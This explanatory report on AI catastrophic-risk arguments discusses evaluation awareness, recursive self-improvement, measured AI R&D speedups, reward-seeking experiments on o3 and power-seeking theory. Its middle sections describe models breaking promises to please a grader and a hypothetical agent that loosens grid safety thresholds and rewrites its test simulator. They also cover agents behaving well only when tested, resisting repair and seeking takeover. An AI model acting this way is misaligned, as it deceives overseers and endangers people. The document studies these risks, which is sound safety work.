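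Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked the models to tell them apart. They asked the models, for example, whether the user already seemed to know what a good answer would look like, and whether a slightly wrong answer would hurt anybody. Each model's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript from real use, with ties counting as half. Scores ranged from 76% to 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. In each commercial family, the newest model scored highest.

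This measures what models can do when asked, and they may not think about it otherwise. But the six open models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) all represented tests and real use differently internally. That paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often stated that it was being tested.

A model with a score near 89% might flag about 80% of tests and 20% of real conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 is a test, 99.6% of the conversations it flags will be real. A reckless model that treated every flagged conversation as a simulation would mistake a fifth of its real work for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did. False alarms would be much less of a problem for a misaligned model that behaved well whenever it suspected a test, since it would miss only a fifth of its opportunities to misbehave.

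Such a model would still mistake one test in five for real use, so there would be a 99% chance that it mistook at least one of 20 independent tests. If the tests share telltale details, however, the 20 might be worth only five independent ones, and the chance would fall to 67%. Evaluators can raise the chance by building tests in different ways, for example by basing some on real conversations.

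## Improving its own abilities

Evaluators have to repeat their tests whenever an agent changes, and Mariven thinks a superagent would keep changing itself. An agent with the tenth property, meta-agency, treats itself as a system and looks for what limits its performance. It predicts what different changes would do, perhaps by simulating altered versions of itself, and makes the best changes.

After the workshop, for example, the organiser might review its logs and find that chasing late replies took half of its working time, while writing invitations took 5%. Halving the time spent on replies would save 25% of the total, while eliminating the invitation work would save only 5%, so it would start with the replies. It could have 1,000 copies of itself organise simulated workshops with a new style of reminder, and 1,000 more with the old one. If the success rate was 60% with the old style and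 70% with the new, the difference would almost certainly not be due to chance, though it could be with only 100 copies using each style.

People can't test themselves like this. A researcher who tries a new method at one workshop never finds out how the same workshop would have gone with the old one. But the agent's results are only as reliable as its simulation. If the simulated speakers don't mind five reminders a day, the agent may adopt a method that annoys real speakers.

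### Methods, tools and successor models

The quickest way for an agent to improve is to use a better working method within a task, such as writing all the invitations from one template. The improvement ends with the task unless the agent records the method. A better method can help a lot even when the model stays the same. Choudhury and colleagues made language models much better at a guessing game by having them estimate the value of each question before asking it.

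Better tools and scaffolds last longer and help every agent that uses them. The shared map in the first Fermat project was an improvement of this kind. Humans had to set it up, but agents with strong meta-agency would have done so themselves.

An agent can also help to train a successor model. This could provide abilities that no scaffold can, but it requires far more computing power and time. It is also an odd sort of self-improvement, because the successor is a different model and may have different goals. An agent with stable goals of its own would face the same problem as its developers, who must make sure that a more capable system pursues the goals they intended. It might therefore prefer to improve its tools rather than train a successor.

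### The condition for runaway growth

Any of these changes might make the agent better at finding further improvements. Let g be the size of the first gain, and suppose that each gain produces another one k times as large. If k is below 1, the total is:

g + kg + k²g + … = g/(1 − k)

The total is twice the first gain when k is 0.5 and ten times when k is 0.9. When k is 1 or more, the total has no limit. This process, in which AI improves AI and the improved AI makes further improvements, is called recursive self-improvement.

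| Total gain, as a multiple of the first | k = 0.5 | k = 0.9 | k = 1 | k = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 5 rounds | 1.9 | 4.1 | 5 | 6.1 |
| After 10 rounds | 2.0 | 6.5 | 10 | 15.9 |
| After 20 rounds | 2.0 | 8.8 | 20 | 57 |
| Eventually | 2 | 10 | no limit | no limit |

After five rounds, the totals for k = 0.9 and k = 1.1 are still fairly close, so it would be hard to tell early on which process was under way. The formula also leaves out time. Twenty rounds at k = 1.1 would take 20 years if each round meant spending a year building a successor, but less than two years if each meant spending a month improving tools.

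In practice, k, the ratio of each gain to the previous one, would probably fall as the agent used up the easy improvements. If k started at 1.5 and fell by 0.1 each round, the total gain would level off at about 27 times the first gain. So even if self-improvement must eventually stop, it may not be safe.

### Computing power, slow experiments and scarce judgment

Limited computing power could keep k low. If each successor needs ten times as much computation as the last, a lab may have to wait for new data centres however good its ideas are. But better ideas can partly replace hardware. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated in 2025 that the computation needed to train a model of given performance was falling by a factor of about three each year.

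Some experiments also take a long time. If a new model requires two months of research and then four months of training, infinitely fast research would shorten the cycle only from six months to four. Smaller experiments are quicker, but their results don't always hold in large training runs.

Somebody also has to decide which experiments are worth running, and models are still weak at tasks that require judgment. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the company's agents wrote. As agents take over other work, the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more of researchers' time. By Amdahl's law, if judgment accounts for 10% of the work and AI can't speed it up, research can go at most ten times faster.

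### Research tasks at OpenAI

In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, but their success rate varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

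These results bear mainly on successor models, since the tasks are part of building them. Completing 46% of the tasks doesn't amount to doing 46% of the research, because researchers still have to delegate the tasks and check the results. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and delegating and checking it takes half an hour. If the researcher has to redo every failed task, the average time per task is 0.5 + 0.54 × 3, or about 2.1 hours, so the work goes 1.4 times as fast. At March's success rate of 23%, it would have gone only 1.07 times as fast, so doubling the success rate can turn agents from barely worth using into a substantial help.

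Longer tasks still required more supervision. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Even so, by mid-August the researchers' agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every eight-hour day of human work.

### The same task with an older and a newer model

Measuring how much AI speeds people up has become harder. An early METR trial found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers down by 20% in the first half of 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why a repeat gave unreliable results. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made the measured benefit too low. Some participants ran several agents at once, so it was hard to tell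 how long each task had taken.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the first problem by giving every participant an AI model. In this pilot, METR randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model extra training. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

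This result is relevant to tools because the participants were improving a piece of software. It also connects two kinds of self-improvement, since a better model helped people improve a tool for training models. But it comes from a single task whose outcome a computer can measure. It also compares two models, so it doesn't show how much either of them helps compared with working alone.

### Twice the pace at Anthropic

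METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most directly relevant to successor models. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

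The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make the later speedup look larger. METR also relied on evidence that Anthropic didn't allow it to publish, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

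METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, then without AI it would be about 1.2 times the old pace. So far AI has mostly helped people do research, and it can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls, Anthropic's employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. These polls are loose evidence, but they don't necessarily conflict with METR's much lower estimate. If employees' own work once took up 55% of the time needed to produce a better model, and nothing else has sped up, making that work 12 times faster would roughly double the overall pace.

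People also change what they work on when some tasks become quicker. One researcher told METR that the team used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tries far more ideas. The extra experiments are presumably less valuable on average, or the team would have run them before. For this reason, METR distinguishes between speed on old tasks, speed on new tasks and the value of the work. In its survey of 349 technical workers in various jobs, the median reported increase in value was only 1.4 to 2 times.

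The amount of code is similarly hard to interpret. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled each researcher's effective output. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good as the old and no more verbose, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

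Even if the pace has exactly doubled, we can't tell what k is. In a simple model, a lab's staff add one unit of progress per round, and its AI adds k times the previous round's progress. If k is 0.5, progress per round rises from 1 to 1.5 and then 1.75, and levels off at 2. If k is 1, it rises from 1 to 2, 3 and 4, and never levels off. A lab moving twice as fast as before could be on either path, and we would need later measurements to tell which.

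Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is some evidence for the second path, but Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of several bottlenecks.

### Safety tests before and after an improvement

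Modest self-improvement can have a large effect because it can raise all the other abilities at once. Suppose a project succeeds only if the agent chooses the right task, plans it well, carries it out and catches its own mistakes. If the agent has an independent 70% chance of doing each, the project succeeds 24% of the time. Raising one of these chances to 80% increases the success rate to 27%, but raising all four to 80% increases it to 41%.

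Each improvement can also make earlier safety tests misleading. A developer who had tested the Fermat agents only with their first scaffold might have concluded that the agents couldn't manage a project of that size. Better tools can therefore make a system more dangerous without a new model to prompt new tests.

Tests at public release may come too late, because a company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, and by then the model may have helped build the next one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review appeared in November, almost four months later. If Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled, it would have made as much progress in that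 time as it used to make in more than seven months.

Faster research could also help with safety, since an automated AI researcher could work on alignment. OpenAI makes this argument but warns that alignment may not keep pace, and says it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist has called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

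Restricting one model may not slow a company down much. In August, OpenAI tightened security around its Astra models after early signs that they might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra models fell by 59%, but increased work on other models offset about 85% of the drop.

A developer who wants a safety judgment to last could require a margin. If the relevant ability doubles every d months and a model is a factor of M below the dangerous level, its successors should stay below that level for about:

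T = d × log₂ M

With a doubling time of four months, a fourfold margin lasts eight months. If AI doubles the pace of progress, the margin lasts only four months. A new scaffold could use up some of the margin in a day, so the developer would also have to repeat the tests after every major change to the agent's tools.

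## Which capabilities would make an AI system catastrophic

To keep a margin below the dangerous level, a developer has to know where that level is. No single ability determines it, because the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe depends on several conditions being true together. For example, a system that plans brilliantly can't carry out its plans if it isn't connected to other systems, and an agent with a thousand copies poses little threat if they only sort invoices.

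A catastrophe here means that people permanently lose control of their future to AI systems. People could also do enormous harm by using AI as a weapon, even if the AI had no goals of its own.

### Five premises

The argument has five premises:

1. Developers will build AI systems with abilities that bring great power.
2. These abilities will come together in agents that have goals.
3. Some of these agents will be misaligned.
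4. Power will help the misaligned agents achieve their goals, so they will seek it.
5. The defences against them will fail.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out a similar argument in six premises. He gave a 65% chance that it would be possible and affordable to build the relevant systems by 2070, and about a 5% chance that all six premises would hold by then. The other five therefore had a combined probability of about 8%, the same as if each had a 60% chance of being true given the ones before it. Someone can thus find every premise more likely than not and still expect no catastrophe. Small changes in these estimates matter, since 70% for each of the five would raise the total to 11%. Carlsmith raised his own estimate to more than 10% in 2022.

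The premise about abilities has become much easier to accept since 2021. AI systems can now out-argue champion debaters and complete software tasks that take a person a week. The other premises are harder to check by testing what a model can do.

### What a dangerous system needs

Carlsmith's argument is about systems that meet three conditions:

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.
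- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans to achieve objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness: its model of the world is good enough to represent what would happen if it gained or kept power over people, and it uses this model when it plans.

AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human Go players, makes plans, but it models only the game of Go. A language model can write an excellent business plan without planning in Carlsmith's sense, because it doesn't choose the words to make the business succeed. To have strategic awareness, a system should be able to predict, about as well as a person, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off. It is hard to tell whether current models use such predictions in their own plans.

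The superagent that organises workshops lacks advanced capability in this sense, because organising workshops brings hardly any power. Carlsmith deliberately set his conditions low, so some systems that meet them might not be threatening either. He doubts that any threshold of capability is both necessary and sufficient for danger.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) claim in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a dangerous AI needs intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions open to it). A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but can't move, may be very intelligent but has no affordances. If the claim is right, removing any one of the three would prevent most ways of losing control of an AI.

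Carlsmith's conditions do not include affordances, and even a system that only answers questions could meet them. Restricting a system to answering questions offers some protection, but people act on the answers. Bengio and colleagues accept that an AI isolated on one computer could still influence its operators. They add that internet access gives an AI more power than it might seem, since the head of an organisation can now do the whole job remotely. One ability can therefore partly replace another. For example, a very persuasive system needs few other means of action because it can get people to act for it.

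Bengio and colleagues propose building a "Scientist AI" that has no goals and only estimates how likely statements are to be true. Researchers could use it to develop theories, or to block an agent's action when the estimated probability of harm was too high. But they acknowledge that a user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent with a certain goal would do next and doing it. A fairly simple scaffold could automate this, so it may be easier to add goals to a capable system than to keep them out.

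### Services instead of agents

Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that advanced AI could be a large collection of services, each doing a limited task with limited resources, rather than a general agent. One might translate documents and another design circuits, while others develop new services. Together they could do whatever people wanted from a superintelligence, including AI research, without any one system pursuing goals of its own in the wider world.

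This is plausible for many tasks. Carlsmith notes that translating a language or classifying proteins doesn't seem to require plans about the world. He adds that people have often been wrong about which abilities an AI will need, because they assume it will do a task the way humans do.

However, a collection of services can act as an agent. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a company replaces its chief executive's strategic planning with several systems. One proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. Together the systems pursue higher earnings, although none of them does so alone.

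The separate parts make it easier for a person to check the work between them. But if the company makes 100 decisions a day and each check takes six minutes, the checks take ten hours, while a rival that checks only every tenth decision spends one hour. Carlsmith expects such pressures to favour full automation, and Bengio and colleagues think that competition between companies and between countries selects for more autonomous AI.

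Customers may want agents too. Carlsmith quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who argues that people want to be at their destination rather than get good directions to it. His view fits the market so far, since the leading developers now compete to build agents that can work for days without help.

Drexler's picture still describes some current AI systems. Subagents do limited tasks, and the Fermat agents had no more work once they finished the proof. Demand is clear for agents that complete a project, but less clear for agents that pursue one goal for many years. Companies might prefer to give an agent a new task every week, which would keep its goals short-term even if its abilities kept growing.

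### Learning to please the grader

Even if developers choose an agent's tasks carefully, training may give it a goal they didn't intend. In reinforcement learning, a grader, often a program, scores what the model does. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that tries to do what they want will behave just like one that tries to get a high score.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to separate the two. The researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a programming task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

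They did this with an earlier and a later version of OpenAI's o3, both from a training run that included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing tasks | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

A model that followed the leadership's wishes would have shown the opposite pattern. The difference between the two copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so by the later stage the model's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader rewarded. The researchers trained these beliefs into the model instead of stating them in the prompt, because the model might have disbelieved such a statement or recognised it as a test.

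o3 is an old model by now, and the released version did have safety training, so these percentages don't describe a product. The trend matters more. On average across 14 sets of programming tests, later versions also sided more often with the grader against users or developers, though the strength of the trend varied. When the conflict was only between users and developers, the model's preference changed much less. Developers have since expanded reinforcement learning a great deal, and Højmark and colleagues expect this to make reward-seeking more common.

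A reward-seeking model may be very helpful in ordinary use, and it doesn't necessarily seek power. But it can pass a safety test just because it predicts that the grader will reward good behaviour. Training it to stop misbehaving may teach it only what that grader rewards. Developers have little reason to expect the same good behaviour when the model predicts that nobody is grading it.

### Objectives that become unsafe as agents improve

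An agent that pursues the objective its developers gave it can still cause a disaster if they left something out. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that maintains a power grid's software. It is rewarded for keeping outages rare and for passing regular tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds and then changes the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. The agent does very well on both measures until a catastrophic blackout occurs. A less capable agent would probably have done no harm, because the engineers would have rejected its code.

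The engineers could correct this objective if they noticed the problem in time, but there may be too many other possible problems to list in advance. Marklund and colleagues prove a version of this for objectives that score only outcomes and stay fixed while a very capable agent pursues them. To be safe, such an objective must contain at least this many bits of information about what people want:

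I ≥ D/p

Here, p is the average chance that a capable agent could bring about one particular outcome if it tried, taken for the outcome that is easiest to bring about. D measures the gap between the lowest acceptable performance, v, and the performance a that we would expect if the agent pursued an arbitrary objective, with an allowance for variation:

D = v log₂(v/a) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − a))

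If v is 0.5 and a is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the objective needs at least 2.3 billion bits. A person who says which of two outcomes is better provides at most one bit, so developers would need at least 2.3 billion such answers. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the power-grid agent might need far more, perhaps millions or billions of terabytes.

The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome tells the agent nothing about the value of another. Human preferences are much more regular, since someone who dislikes one blackout will probably dislike the next. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with the same value and argue that the requirement could remain just as large, but their argument depends on another simplification. Language models also learn a great deal about human preferences from their training text, which counts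 towards the requirement.

The result also doesn't directly cover today's models, because developers train them for a limited time and then stop changing them. It is best read as a warning against giving a very capable agent a fixed objective and leaving it alone. Developers could instead keep revising the objective as they see what the agent does, or limit how hard the agent pursues it. Marklund and colleagues prove that an imperfect objective can be useful when the agent's capabilities are limited enough, which they call "Goldilocks' Law". A superagent's efficiency and persistence would make such a limit harder to maintain.

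### When an agent would seek power

A misaligned agent isn't necessarily a threat to everyone. Carlsmith imagines another power-grid AI that supplies only one of two towns during certain storms. This would be harmful, but people could notice and fix it. The AI would be much more dangerous if it resisted the repair or broke into other computers to get more processing power.

An agent might do these things because they serve instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help it achieve many other goals. Money, computing power and continued operation would help an agent organise a workshop or cure malaria. Carlsmith gives the example of simple AI agents that OpenAI trained to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world. They learned to seize blocks and ramps and lock them in place, although they earned rewards only for hiding or finding.

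Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examines how far the usefulness of power for many goals lets us predict that capable agents will seek it. He represents an agent with unknown goals by assigning random values to possible outcomes. An agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes.

Suppose an agent can go to a café that serves only tea or to one that serves tea and coffee. If it prefers coffee, it will choose the second café. If it prefers tea, the cafés are equally good and it can toss a coin. An agent with random tastes will therefore choose the café with more options three times out of four. When a resource helps an agent achieve its goals whatever they are, as money often does, almost every agent will prefer to have it.

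Real choices usually involve giving up some options to get others. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and the agent can have either a veto or a boost. The veto removes one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely, while the boost makes one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. The better choice depends on the agent's goals:

| Agent | Chance of a good outcome with the veto | With the boost |
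|---|---|---|
| Happy with nine of the ten outcomes | 100% | 92% |
| Happy with only one outcome | 11% | 25% |

Tarsney uses a general version of this example to prove that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will prefer. The exception is when an agent can get nearly absolute power, which is better than almost any alternative whatever its goals. The usefulness of power is therefore most informative about agents that have a good chance of taking control of nearly everything. It may not be very informative about agents in a world where even the most powerful have rivals and seeking power is risky.

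How much risk an agent accepts depends on what it would get by cooperating. Let 1 be the value to the agent of taking control, 0 the value of failing and being shut down, and s the value of continuing to work for people. An agent that cares only about these outcomes should try to take control if its chance of success is greater than s. If cooperating is worth 90% as much to the agent as taking control, it needs a better than 90% chance of success, but if cooperating is worth only 5% as much, a 6% chance is enough. Agents with modest goals that people are willing to satisfy should therefore be safer than agents that always want more.

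Carlsmith makes the related point that few people devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. A tireless agent with thousands of copies would find many kinds of power much easier to get than humans do.

Training might also make an agent averse to power, or make it ignore plans that involve seizing power. Carlsmith accepts this possibility because he regards the link between misalignment and power-seeking as an empirical claim. But the agent would have to consistently ignore such plans even though it understood that power would help it. The models in the 2026 security tests didn't ignore smaller steps of this kind, such as looking for money and creating fake accounts.

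### Agents that developers can't safely test

Michael Cohen and colleagues argued in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024) that testing for power-seeking before release is unlikely to work for sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. These are AI systems that plan towards a goal over a long period and prefer the plans they expect to serve it best. If people reward such an agent but can withhold the reward, the agent could get more in the long run by taking control of the reward itself. It then has a reason to remove people from the process if it gets the chance.

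A test of whether an agent would escape human control could cause the disaster it was meant to prevent if it gives the agent a real chance to escape. A capable agent may notice when it has no real chance, and behave well during the test. Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should not allow developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

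The security tests of 2026 were a mild example of this problem, because the models' internet access made them both more revealing and more dangerous. The problem is less severe for current models because they sometimes mistake a test for real use. Developers can also give a weak agent a real opportunity to escape, since it would probably fail. But good behaviour in such a test is weak evidence about a stronger successor, because by the calculation above, even a misaligned agent should cooperate while its chance of success is below s.

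A ban would also be hard to define, because time horizons don't show how far ahead a model plans. If Barak and Edelman are right that planning far ahead brings little extra power, society would lose little from the ban, but it would also prevent less harm.

Monitoring is a further defence, but it can miss incidents even when a model isn't hiding anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first scanned about 141,000 test transcripts for such incidents but missed one from January 2026, which it found only in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or worse severity.

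People respond to warnings, which is a reason to doubt that defences will fail. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some training to improve safety after the recent incidents. But they had to notice the incidents to respond, and an agent with better foresight would cause fewer noticeable incidents.

### Three uneven systems

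Because AI capabilities are uneven, a system might have some of the dangerous properties in an extreme form and lack others. Each of these imaginary systems makes a different premise false:

| System | Premise that fails | What could make it true |
|---|---|---|
| A strong planner with few copies | Defences will fail | More computing power |
| Many copies with poor judgment | Powerful abilities come together in one agent | A better model |
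| A strong persuader with no long-term goal | Power helps the agent achieve its goals | A long-term task, or a user with a long-term goal |

Suppose the strong planner is misaligned and has only ten copies. It might devise a plan that requires 500 conversations on the same day, but it couldn't hold them all itself, and defenders would have only ten copies to find and shut down. It wouldn't need new abilities to overcome these limits, because with enough stolen or rented computing power it could start thousands of copies in an afternoon. Its plans would probably begin with getting that computing power, so defenders should watch for unexplained use of it.

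The many copies with poor judgment most closely resemble the AI systems of 2026. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated had solved. But it occasionally misread subtle instructions, and in a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. A million such agents might cause a terrible accident. To take control from people who were resisting, though, they would have to keep making good decisions for months, and a careless agent could expose the plan at any time. However, a new model with better judgment could replace every copy at once.

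The persuader can change people's minds about almost anything, but its goal ends with the conversation, so having power afterwards wouldn't help it. This short-term goal protects people only from the persuader's own goals, because someone else could give it a long-term one. A politician could use it to stay in office for decades, or a company could give it a memory and tell it to increase sales for the next ten years.

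These systems could also make up for each other's weaknesses. If a company sold access to the persuader, the planner could use it to hold the 500 conversations. Drexler's services create a similar problem, because an agent that can buy excellent hacking or engineering doesn't need to be good at either.

### Low risk because of limited capabilities

In August 2026, Anthropic assessed the risk from its models as of July and raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In October, METR staff members Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight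 to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither.

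In terms of the five premises, this means that the models were safe mainly because they weren't yet capable enough to be dangerous. But AI companies are working hard to make them more capable. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model is capable of taking control, a 20% chance that such a model would try, and a 50% chance that the defences would then fail. The total risk is 0.1%. If the chance that the model is capable rises to 50% and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 5%. To bring it back to 0.1%, developers would have to reduce the combined chance of an attempt and a failed defence from 10% to 0.2%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much safety might depend on models' limited capabilities.

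The limits METR found may not last long. In June, METR thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate leading AI research projects lasting several weeks, but METR's tasks were too easy to show how capable the model could be. If time horizons have continued to double every 3.6 months, they have grown about 2.5-fold since mid-July.

A developer that can no longer rely on its models' limited capabilities to keep them safe needs good evidence that the models are aligned or that its safeguards work. Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests, as it might with a reward-seeking model. Cotra thinks it is hard to say with confidence how high the risk could be even a few months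 ahead.

The safeguards would matter most if a model were misaligned in nearly everything it did and nobody knew. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes this as very unlikely, but claims only that the safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it happens.
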